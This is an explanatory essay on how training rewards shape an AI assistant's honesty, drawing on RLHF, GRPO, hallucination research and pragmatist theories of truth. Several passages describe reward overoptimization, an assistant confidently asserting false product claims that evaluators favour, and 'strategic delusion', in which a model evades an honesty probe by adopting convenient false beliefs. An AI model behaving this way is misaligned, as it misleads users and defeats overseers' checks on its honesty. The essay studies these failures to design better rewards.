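# Training AI Assistants to Be Honest: Rewards for Accuracy, Convenience and Durability

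## How a training reward shapes what an assistant says

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that a company has trained to answer questions and carry out requests. Much of what it writes is assertions, which are statements put forward as true, rather than questions, stories or suggestions. Developers shape those assertions in several stages of training, and in the later stages they rely heavily on rewards. A reward, or reward signal, is a number given to each answer the model produces, and training changes the model so that answers with higher numbers become more common. Somebody has to decide what the number measures, which might be whether an answer is accurate, whether it matches what the model believes, whether an evaluator accepts it, whether a user likes it, or whether it still holds up later. A model that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

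### From sampling to reinforcement

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the draws are random, asking the same question ten times can produce ten different answers, some true and some false. Training with rewards depends on this variety because it works by favouring some answers over others.

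The probabilities first come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Pretraining alone does not produce an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about a governor, an executive order and a gambling law. Developers therefore continue training on well-formed sample answers, from which the model learns to answer a question and stop. This stage still works token by token, raising the probability of the particular words in the samples.

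Rewards apply to whole answers. The training program samples several answers from the model to each of many questions, gets a score for each answer, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It then repeats the process, often with the same questions. Much of the method's appeal is that people only need a way to score the model's answers and don't have to write ideal ones themselves.

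A training update uses an answer and its reward score, but not the reason for the score. If a false answer scores well, training makes it more likely, just as it would a true answer.

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values, so that no single score can change the model very much. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty limits how much the model changes, but it doesn't affect whether the score encourages good changes.

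### Where the number comes from

For most questions people ask an assistant, no program can compute how good an answer is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by asking people to compare answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that became standard, which they used at OpenAI to build InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers and then ranked the model's answers to each prompt from best to worse. The team used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single score, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. In the last stage, the reward model alone scored answers to about 31,000 prompts, with no labels from contractors.

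The link between rankings and scores is a simple formula. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people chose tend to outscore the ones they rejected. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own.

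What such a score measures depends on who compared the answers and what information they had. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and do not claim that it captures human values in general. With the same formula, the score will tend to track truth if the contractors chose answers they had checked and found true, but will track how confident an answer sounds if they chose on that basis. Developers can also replace the contractors with another language model, which makes comparisons much cheaper, but the score still depends on what the judge can see.

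When a program can check the answer to a question, developers can replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, which the program computes by testing the output or comparing it with a reference answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its method gives a fixed positive reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where verifiable rewards apply. Mathematics has software that verifies results, code has tests, formal logic has proof checkers, games have a winner, and some factual questions have an entry in a database. Advice about which sofa to buy has no such check. Developers commonly use both reward models and verifiable rewards, at different stages of training the same model.

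### Scoring answers against each other

The training program has to turn the scores, whatever their source, into changes to the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics, introduced a widely used method for this called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of answers to one question. Each answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If four answers score 6, 4, 3 and 3, the average is 4 and the differences from it are +2, 0, −1 and −1. The standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update reinforces the answer that scored 6, gives the one that scored 4 no push in either direction, and makes the other two less likely. If the other three answers had scored 8, 9 and 9, the average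 would have been 8, and the update would have made the same 6-point answer less likely.

If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Lambert reports that many developers therefore select questions that the starting model gets right between 20% and 80% of the time. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a different update rule for the same kind of training, notes that the estimate also depends on the group's size and how varied its rewards are. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers score the same, so some researchers leave that step out.

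Training judges each answer relative to the others in its group, which matters for honesty. If all four answers in a group are false, training still reinforces the one with the highest score. A true answer with a respectable score can become less likely if the others score better.

### The reward as a proxy

A reward is a proxy for something the developers want but cannot measure directly, such as a correct or useful answer. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them to steer the economy. It is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the number of cars sold may be a good sign of how a dealership is doing, but once the dealer pays staff by that number, they will sell cars at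 a loss.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied Goodhart's law to reward models. They use "overoptimization" to mean training against the proxy so much that it harms the true objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more sharply as the stretch of training where every further gain in the proxy lowers the true reward. This differs from overfitting, the more familiar failure in which a model memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones. An overoptimized model may score well on new questions too, because the fault is in what the scores measure.

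Part of the reason is noise. If the score equals an answer's true quality plus a random error, picking the highest-scoring answers partly means picking those whose errors raised their scores the most. Gao and colleagues show that when quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the share of an apparent gain that is real equals the variance of the quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points better.

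Noise of this kind makes progress slower than it looks, but only a systematic error can turn progress into decline. An error is systematic when some feature of an answer raises its score without making the answer better. Lambert mentions long, confident-sounding answers and strings of rare tokens that happen to raise the output of a particular reward model. Once such a feature appears during training, further training makes it more common.

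A checker avoids the errors of a reward model, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents as its key advantage. On that account, the only remaining failure is an answer that passes the check without being correct, but this includes many cases. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, consider a model that has to say whether a computer program is correct. Because tests can expose faults but cannot prove that there are none, a reward that relies on tests rewards the verdict "correct" on every faulty program whose fault they miss. In one of their examples, a function should compute the nth term of an arithmetic progression as a + (n − 1)d, but it computes a + (n − 2)d instead. A test with d = 0 does not reveal the error. A checker is therefore also a proxy for correctness, though usually a much closer one than a reward model.

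### A shopper asks about a television

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the differences between rewards with a simulated shop. A customer has a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution (about four times the pixels of 4K). A chatbot has a sheet of each product's features, which the customer cannot see and has to ask about. The sheet lists each feature as present, absent or "not specified".

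Suppose the customer asks whether the cheapest television has an 8K screen, the sheet does not give the resolution, and one in five televisions like this one has 8K. The assistant might give any of these four replies.

- "Yes, it has 8K." The assistant has no evidence for this, and it will be false four times in five.
- "The sheet does not say." This is certainly true, and it leaves the customer to find out elsewhere.
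- "Probably not, about 20% likely." This commits the assistant to an estimate, which here is a good one.
- "Its picture is superb." This has the ring of an answer and tells the customer nothing about resolution.

The table lists the reply that each kind of reward would favour. These are deductions from the set-up, and different assumptions would change some of them.

| What the reward pays for | Reply it favours | Reason |
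|---|---|---|
| 1 point for matching the real screen, 0 for anything else | "Probably not", counted as a "no" | Right four times in five |
| The same, plus 0.9 points for admitting ignorance | "The sheet does not say" | A certain 0.9 beats an average of 0.8 |
| A stated probability that fits the outcomes | "Probably not, about 20% likely" | The only reply with a probability in it |
| Agreement with the model's own estimate | "Probably not, about 20% likely" | Provided the model's estimate is 20% |
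| Approval from evaluators who cannot see the sheet | "Yes, it has 8K" | Direct, confident and what the customer hoped for |
| The customer's rating on the spot, with unsupported specifications struck out | "Its picture is superb" | Pleasant, and no specification to strike out |
| The customer's rating after learning the real resolution | Either of the two cautious replies | Neither leads to a purchase the customer regrets |
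| Surviving a challenger who can open the sheet | "The sheet does not say" | The challenger finds that it is so |

GRPO compares each reply's reward with the average for its group. Suppose this television lacks 8K and the four replies in the table form one group. Under the reward in the top row, "Probably not" scores 1 and the other three score 0. The average is 0.25, so "Probably not" is 0.75 above average and each of the others is 0.25 below. Training therefore discourages "The sheet does not say" as strongly as the false "Yes".

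If a reward model supplies the scores, and its training data came from evaluators who never saw the sheet, it might give the same scores as in the earlier calculation: 6 to "Yes, it has 8K", 4 to "Its picture is superb" and 3 to each of the careful replies. Training would then make the false claim more common, leave the empty praise as common as before, and make both careful replies rarer. Liang and colleagues see Goodhart's law at work in such rewards, because an assistant can raise an immediate rating by raising the customer's hopes above what the product can deliver. Evaluators who could open the sheet would probably score the replies differently, and the same calculation would then favour the careful ones.

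## Accuracy, sincerity, justification, usefulness and durability

Each reward in the television shop depends on some property of a reply, and people ordinarily call several of these properties "honesty" or "truth". An assertion is accurate if things are as it states. "This television has 8K" is accurate if the television has 8K, whatever anybody believes or can find out. An assertion is sincere if the speaker believes it, and "honesty" without qualification means sincerity. It is justified if the speaker has enough evidence for it, even if it turns out to be false. It is useful if believing it and acting on it helps someone get what they want. It is durable if people still accept it after later outcomes, challenges, evaluation by other judges or the passage of time.

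Usefulness is similar to convenience, which is whatever makes an assertion easy or pleasant to accept, but a convenient assertion can soon prove useless. A customer in a shop may be pleased to hear that a television has 8K resolution, but the answer is no use if they take the set home and find it has only 4K. For this reason, some developers train assistants on ratings given with hindsight.

The table gives six cases that pull the properties apart. In all of them the assistant believes what it asserts.

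| Case | What happens | Accurate | Justified | Useful to the shopper | Durable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | "It has 8K", copied from a sheet with a typing mistake. The buyer tests the screen and finds 4K. | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lucky guess | "It has 8K", from an overconfident assistant with a blank sheet. It happens to be right. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading truth | "Several sets in this range have 8K." This one does not. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
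| Useful falsehood | "The shop closes at five", from an old notice. It closes at six, and the shopper arrives in good time. | No | Yes | Yes | Until someone comes at half past five |
| Useless truth | "The serial number ends in 7." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unchecked error | "It has 8K", copied from the faulty sheet. The buyer only watches old films and never finds out. | No | Yes | Makes no difference | Yes |

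The sincere error and the unchecked error are the same sentence about the same television, made on the same evidence. They differ in durability only because one buyer checked the claim and the other didn't.

The table has no column for sincerity because every entry would be "yes". An assistant would be insincere if it thought there was only a 20% chance that the television had 8K but answered "It has 8K" anyway, even if the television did have 8K.

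### Why sincerity and evidence are not enough

The Australian philosopher Huw Price argues that conversation depends on three norms, or standards by which speakers can fault one another (*The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019). Speakers break the norm of sincerity, which Price calls "subjective assertibility", when they assert something they don't believe. They break the norm of justification, or "personal warranted assertibility", when they assert something on too little evidence. They break the norm of truth when what they assert is false, even if they believe it and have enough evidence for it.

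Two assistants might have different product sheets for the same television, one listing 8K and the other 4K. Each believes its own sheet and has decent evidence, so both meet the norms of sincerity and justification. If those were the only norms, the assistants would have nothing to discuss, like two customers, one of whom likes the picture while the other doesn't. In Price's words, differences of opinion "would simply slide past one another". Under the norm of truth, at least one assistant is wrong, although neither is to blame, and this gives them a reason to check the screen. Price calls this effect "convenient friction".

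Justification alone does not explain why the first assistant ought to reconsider when it learns of the second sheet. The second sheet is evidence against "8K" only for someone who already assumes that both sheets describe the same screen and cannot both be right about it, and the norm of truth supplies that assumption.

Other philosophers accept that truth has some such role but disagree about what it is. Price holds that speakers use "true" and "false" to approve or disapprove of each other's assertions, while *Truth's dialectical role* (2024) argues that they use the words to acknowledge or withhold authority. The American philosopher Richard Rorty disagreed more deeply, as Knowles (2026) explains. He denied that truth is a norm or goal of inquiry, although he also held that truth is not reducible to justification or usefulness. In his view, inquirers can only justify their beliefs to other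 people, and aiming at something further adds only what he called "the banal thought that we might be wrong".

Rorty may have a point about a single inquirer who has only the evidence. But a developer with an answer key can tell which of the two assistants was wrong. A reward for sincerity and justification would give both assistants full marks, and only a reward that depends on the screen can distinguish them.

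### Truthful systems and honest systems

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, apply the distinction between accuracy and sincerity to whole AI systems and ask which of the two a public standard should require. They give three definitions:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

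By these definitions, a system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, while an honest system with false beliefs will pass them on. Evans and colleagues add that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. This doesn't follow from the definitions, since a system could state a truth it disbelieves, but it is hard to see how it could do so consistently across thousands of questions. A system that never states or believes anything meets all three definitions, so developers also have to reward answering.

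Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard, partly because checking a statement against the world does not require a theory of what an AI system believes. They would identify a system's beliefs as those that predict its behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind it, but they doubt that this works for every system. A developer who wanted to escape an honesty rule could build a system too opaque to have identifiable beliefs. A large network of AI systems could also mislead people without any one system lying, as a company does when its spokesperson sincerely repeats something that colleagues know to be false.

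Their other objection, which matters more for training, is about incentives. Suppose a reward gives points for sales and deducts points whenever a probe of the model's internals shows that it disbelieves what it asserts. An assistant that tells shoppers "It has 8K" while believing otherwise loses points. It can avoid the deduction by telling the truth, but then it loses sales. If it instead comes to believe that the televisions have 8K, it avoids the deduction and keeps the sales. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion", and it can arise without anyone intending it, because training favours models that score well.

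Since nobody can avoid every falsehood, Evans and colleagues propose a standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. In the television example, the sincere error meets this standard because nothing available to the assistant hinted at a typing mistake. The lucky guess fails even though it is true, because the unqualified claim "It has 8K" was 80% likely to be false and the assistant could have known that. So although the standard aims at accuracy, an evaluator applying it would enforce something close to justification, measured against the evidence that a competent system would have used.

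The misleading but true statement also passes, which they accept in order to keep the rule precise. They call the wider ideal "broad truthfulness", which includes being clear, well calibrated and free of misdirection, and judge it too vague to enforce. Instead, they suggest that users ask a further question, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would think the system had been misleading. An assistant that had said "Several sets in this range have 8K" would then have to admit that it had been misleading or state a plain falsehood.

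They also redefine lying so that it does not depend on intention. An AI "lie" is a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. This is close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk produced without regard for its truth.

### The case for a substitute

Accuracy is awkward to pay for because somebody first has to find out what is accurate. An old tradition in philosophy suggests that this may matter less than it seems. The pragmatists, a school that began in the United States in the 1870s, explained truth through what people do with true beliefs. Their case for letting usefulness or durability stand in for truth runs roughly as follows:

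1. The meaning of a word such as "true" lies in the practical difference that it makes to apply it.
2. The practical difference between true and false beliefs is that true ones stand up to inquiry and guide action well, while false ones eventually let people down.
3. Nobody can compare a belief with the facts except through more experience and more inquiry, so "agreement with reality" contains nothing further for anyone to find out.
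4. Therefore usefulness or durability, over a long enough run, can stand in for truth.

No single pragmatist put it quite like this, and the founders would have quarrelled over the second premise.

The first premise comes from *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), by the logician and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce held that our whole idea of an object is our idea of the practical effects it might have. Calling a thing hard, for instance, means that many other substances will not scratch it. He applied this rule to truth through the example of scientists measuring the speed of light. They use planets, stars and laboratory instruments, and their figures may differ at first but converge as the methods improve. Peirce defined the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He later dropped the talk of fate and described truth as what inquiry would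 settle on if it could go on indefinitely, which is a version of durability.

William James (1907), in *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, emphasized usefulness. In his example, a starving man lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow-path and thinks of a house at the end of it. If there is a house, acting on the thought saves his life. For James, an idea is true in so far as it leads people successfully through experience in this way, and truth "happens to an idea" as events verify it. His best-known formula is that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", though he adds that it must be expedient "in the long run and on the whole".

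Most beliefs never get such a test, which James explained by comparing truth to a credit system. Beliefs circulate like banknotes so long as nobody refuses them, and people accept one another's verifications without repeating them. The system depends on somebody having checked directly, just as a currency needs cash behind it.

John Dewey, the third of the founders, eventually gave up the word "truth". The index of his 527-page *Logic* (1938) has only one reference to it, to a footnote about Peirce. Dewey wrote instead of "warranted assertibility", the status a claim gains by holding up under controlled inquiry. On this view, a claim is a working hypothesis until then, neither true nor false. Dewey still spoke of correspondence, but in the sense that a key fits a lock.

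### What Russell and Moore objected to

G. E. Moore soon attacked the second premise, in a 1908 address on James's lectures to the Aristotelian Society in London. He granted that people verify many true ideas and find many of them useful. But to equate truth with usefulness, James needed every true idea to be useful and every useful idea to be true. The table contains a counterexample to each claim, a useless truth and a useful falsehood.

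James's qualification about the long run offers a partial reply. A shopper who wrongly believes that the shop closes at five gains by it once, but over the years will miss purchases between five and six. Many useful falsehoods stop being useful in this way. But James never specified how long the long run is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and his own example suggests that it may have to be very long. He conceded that Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre of the heavens, was expedient for centuries and is "absolutely" false. In calling it false, James was judging truth by what no further experience would ever overturn, which is nearly Peirce's standard, and treating expediency as a rough guide to truth.

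Bertrand Russell (1910), in *Philosophical Essays*, distinguished two senses of the word "works". Scientists who say a hypothesis works mean that its testable consequences turn out to be true, whereas pragmatists mean that believing it has good effects, including the emotions it produces. The first kind of success is evidence for the hypothesis, but the second may be unrelated to whether it is true. "It has 8K" works in the scientific sense if a test of the screen confirms it, and in the pragmatist sense if believing it makes the customer happy.

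James called the second reading an "impudent slander". He protested that a pragmatist feels constrained by the evidence of the senses and by everything already established, and cannot call a thing true because it is pleasant. Russell had paraphrased James as holding that "a truth is anything which it pays to believe", and in *My Philosophical Development* (1959) he still could not see what else the words could mean. James deserves some sympathy, since the lecture does make consistency with old truths and new facts the most pressing demand on a theory. But even Dewey, who was on James's side, thought James had invited the misunderstanding. In *Essays in Experimental Logic* (1916), Dewey observed that the pragmatic method had served several different purposes and blamed the confusion on James's attempt to combine them.

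Russell challenged the third premise with the example of believing that other people exist. This belief works very well and makes people happy, and it might keep working even if no one else existed. By the pragmatic definition, it could therefore be "true" for someone alone in the universe. That would not comfort someone who fears being alone, because such a person wants other people to exist, not merely a satisfactory belief that they do. Similarly, the customer in the shop wants 8K, not merely a satisfactory belief about having it.

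Pragmatists have answered that they never denied any of this. In *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), James repeated that truth is the agreement of ideas with reality, and that the dispute is over what "agreement" means. The contemporary philosopher Cheryl Misak describes the pragmatist account as an "elucidation" of truth, which traces how the concept works in practice without defining it. This position is sensible, but it is a retreat, because if usefulness and durability only elucidate truth, a belief can be useful, durable and false, and the third premise no longer rules that out.

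Facts that no one will ever recover, such as the contents of lost books, were an especially hard case for Peirce. He replied that it is unphilosophical to assume that a meaningful question would never be answered, however long inquiry continued. Not long before, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. That is a reason for hope, and some of Peirce's defenders now treat it as one. Atkin, in *Intellectual hope as convenient friction*, argues that Price's criticisms of Peirce fail if final agreement among inquirers is an assumption that guides inquiry. On that reading, inquirers have a reason to keep going but no way of telling which of today's beliefs will last.

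### A definition and a criterion

Russell's most useful objection is to the first premise, which ties the meaning of "true" to how people apply the word. A reader can find out whether a library has a book by looking in the catalogue, so the catalogue is a criterion. But "the book is in the library" means that the book is somewhere on the shelves, not that the catalogue lists it. Some books may never have been catalogued, and some entries may be for books that have been lost. Even a perfect catalogue could not replace the books. Russell's general rule is that one property is a criterion of another when the same things have both, and a useful criterion when it is easier to check than the other.

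A pragmatist can reject the distinction. The philosopher Susan Haack has pointed out that, under the pragmatists' own theory of meaning, explaining how people recognise a thing is the same as explaining what the word for it means. Whether that theory is right about meaning in general remains in dispute, but this hardly matters for building rewards. The missing book is a practical problem under either theory, because a reader who trusts the catalogue will walk to an empty shelf.

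Russell also had two objections to using usefulness only as a criterion of truth. First, finding out whether a belief is useful is usually harder than finding out whether it is true. Testing a screen takes a few minutes, while working out whether a purchase improved someone's life could take years. Second, nobody can tell in advance that usefulness goes with truth. To show that it does, people would have to collect many beliefs whose truth they had established by other means and check whether the true ones are the useful ones. The criterion therefore cannot replace independent knowledge of what is true, because people need that knowledge to show that the criterion works.

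The objection about difficulty is weaker for an AI company than it was for Russell. Real usefulness is still hard to measure, but a thumbs-up button makes it easy to measure whether a user liked an answer. This makes convenience a tempting criterion, but it doesn't weaken the objection about credentials.

### Persisting and withstanding

Durability seems a better criterion than usefulness, because false beliefs tend to fail, but this holds only if the beliefs have been tested against the facts. Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), described four ways of settling an opinion, three of which can make a belief last whether or not it is true. The method of tenacity is to hold on to a belief and avoid anything that might disturb it, as when a friend begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Under the method of authority, an institution teaches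 the approved opinion and punishes the alternatives. Peirce thought that some creeds upheld in this way had lasted longer than almost anything except the geological epochs. The a priori method lets people settle on whatever seems agreeable to reason. Only the method of science settles opinion by something outside human opinion, and Peirce argued that it is the only one of the four that can show an inquirer who follows it that a favourite belief was wrong.

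So a belief can persist even if it would not withstand inquiry. Peirce held that people might conceivably all accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts, and it still would not be true, because investigation carried far enough would have led to a different conclusion.

A little arithmetic shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that an assistant asserts "It has 8K" of 100 televisions, of which 20 really have it. If one buyer in four tests the screen, and the tests are reliable, they expose 20 of the 80 false claims. That leaves 80 claims standing, of which 20 are true, or 25%. Survival has barely improved on the original 20%. If nine buyers in ten test the screen, only 8 false claims survive alongside the 20 true ones, and about 71% of the survivors are true. In general, if a share p of the claims is true and testers catch a share c of the false ones, the share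 of survivors that is true is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

When c is zero, the formula gives p, so lasting does not make an untested claim more likely to be true.

Later philosophers have mostly disagreed about how much testing to demand. Rorty once demanded very little, describing truth as what our peers will, other things being equal, "let us get away with saying", a phrase he later called provocative. Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, for a time demanded far more and identified truth with what would be warrantedly assertible under ideal conditions. He gave this up partly because nobody could check whether conditions were ideal without already standing outside the inquiry. Crispin Wright, a British philosopher who declines the pragmatist label, proposed "superassertibility". A statement is superassertible if some obtainable evidence warrants it and would still warrant it however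 closely people examined that evidence and however much they added to it. This is the most precise of these accounts of withstanding inquiry, but superassertibility can't be established by a training run, which has to produce a score after a finite number of checks.

### Choosing what to pay for

Like Russell's library reader consulting the catalogue, a developer who designs a reward relies on a criterion. Consulting the catalogue doesn't change it, but training changes the answers that the criterion is supposed to sort, so Goodhart's law applies. The criterion therefore has to correlate with accuracy among the answers the model gives after training, and evidence from before training is not enough to show that it does.

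Where someone can check accuracy with reasonable effort, the pragmatists' argument gives no reason to reward a substitute. Even James's credit system needed someone to verify some beliefs directly. Where no one can check, the developer needs a sample of questions with independently known answers to measure how often high-scoring answers are accurate, and needs to repeat the measurement as training continues. Comparing evaluators' approval with users' satisfaction would not measure accuracy, because evaluators and users can both favour an inaccurate answer.

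A reward for durability should credit a claim for the tests it has passed, not for the time it has lasted. Otherwise an unchecked error can score as well as a verified truth, and a model can raise its score by making claims that nobody will check. A reward for usefulness has to specify whose purposes count and when usefulness is measured, since a false "yes" to a buyer's question may serve the seller well until the return period ends. Sincerity is worth rewarding when nobody can check the facts, because it at least gives the user the model's own best estimate. But a model rewarded only for sincerity could still adopt convenient false beliefs and state them sincerely.

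Rewarding accuracy alone also leaves a gap. James gave the example of someone who asks the time and is told that James lives at 95 Irving Street. The answer may be true, but James had no duty to give it. A reward for accuracy alone would give full marks to an answer that stated the television's serial number. One remedy is to check answers for accuracy or justification first, then reward usefulness only among those that pass. "The sheet does not say" then scores higher than the serial number, and a false "It has 8K" gets no reward if the check catches it, however pleased the customer is.

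## Rewards for right answers and for admitting ignorance

The simplest reward for accuracy compares an answer with a reference and gives 1 point for a match and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a false answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring is a main reason models still produce confident falsehoods, called hallucinations, despite much training meant to remove them.

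### Why a point for being right trains guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. If the student's best guess has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it is better than leaving a blank whenever p is above zero. Even someone with no idea of a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of guessing it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

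With these rewards, GRPO would train a model over many questions to answer instead of abstaining. An abstention that scores 0 can never score above its group's average, and it becomes less likely whenever a guess in the group happens to be right. The false guesses in that group also become less likely, but the correct one becomes more likely.

A pretrained model often has to guess at facts that follow no pattern and appear only once in the training text, such as the birthdays of obscure people. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

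*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about published tests, which matter because developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. It gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy.

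### What an error should cost

The remedy is to make errors cost more than abstentions. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses L points. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A developer who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold t can set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

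L = t / (1 − t).

For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3. A model with a 75% chance of being right earns an average of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 by answering, the same as by abstaining. At 80% it gains an average of 0.2 by answering, and at 60% it loses 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9.

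In the television shop, "No" is right four times in five. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, it earns 0.2 points on average, which is still more than "The sheet does not say" earns. With a penalty of 9, it averages −1, and "The sheet does not say" scores higher. A developer can get the same result without negative numbers by giving t points for an abstention and 0 for an error, since this only shifts and rescales the scores. The earlier table did this by giving 0.9 points for admitting ignorance.

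Engineers have had a rule of this kind for classifiers since 1970, and some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, took marks off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question. The right threshold depends on the stakes, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A model given the penalty can limit its guesses to questions where guessing is harmless.

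They tried this on four leading models of late 2025, with and without a simple method for reducing errors in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the question stated no penalty, the method lowered accuracy for all four, for example from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the method raised all four scores, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. Without the method, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the penalty is therefore not enough to make it weigh its own ignorance correctly. This experiment changed only the prompts, so it did not test whether a penalty works as a training reward.

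A developer who doesn't want to choose one threshold can combine the scheme across many. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this produces a sound reward for stated confidence.

### Training with three values

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with the penalty set to 1. A right answer earned +1, an abstention 0 and a false answer −1, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right was above 50%. For comparison, they also trained models with a two-valued reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and false answers.

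The two rewards differ most when a group contains only abstentions and false answers. The two-valued reward scores them all −1, so every advantage is zero. The three-valued reward scores the abstentions above the group's average, which reinforces them. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest under both rewards, and in training the three-valued reward made abstentions rarer in such groups. The three-valued reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model never gets right, but tends to discourage it on questions the model sometimes gets right.

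The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions supplied with web pages that may contain the answer. A larger model judged each answer against a reference answer. The table shows results on CRAG for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, when it could read the retrieved pages.

| Training method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
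| Imitating the reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| The same, with "I don't know" as the reference where 256 attempts all failed (R-Tuning) | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| A reward model trained to value knowing one's limits (RLKF) | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-valued reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the exam argument. The three-valued reward halved the errors but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. Across all four benchmarks that Wei and colleagues used, accuracy fell further, from 52.2% with the two-valued reward to 44.4% with the three-valued one, but errors fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

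The clearest evidence that a simple reward for accuracy teaches models to guess comes from the tests without retrieved pages, where the models had to rely on memory. In those tests, the two-valued reward raised Llama's average accuracy from 32.1% to 36.7% and its errors from 53.1% to 63.3%. Llama abstained less often, and more than two thirds of the extra answers were wrong. With the three-valued reward, accuracy was 31.0% and errors were 20.5%.

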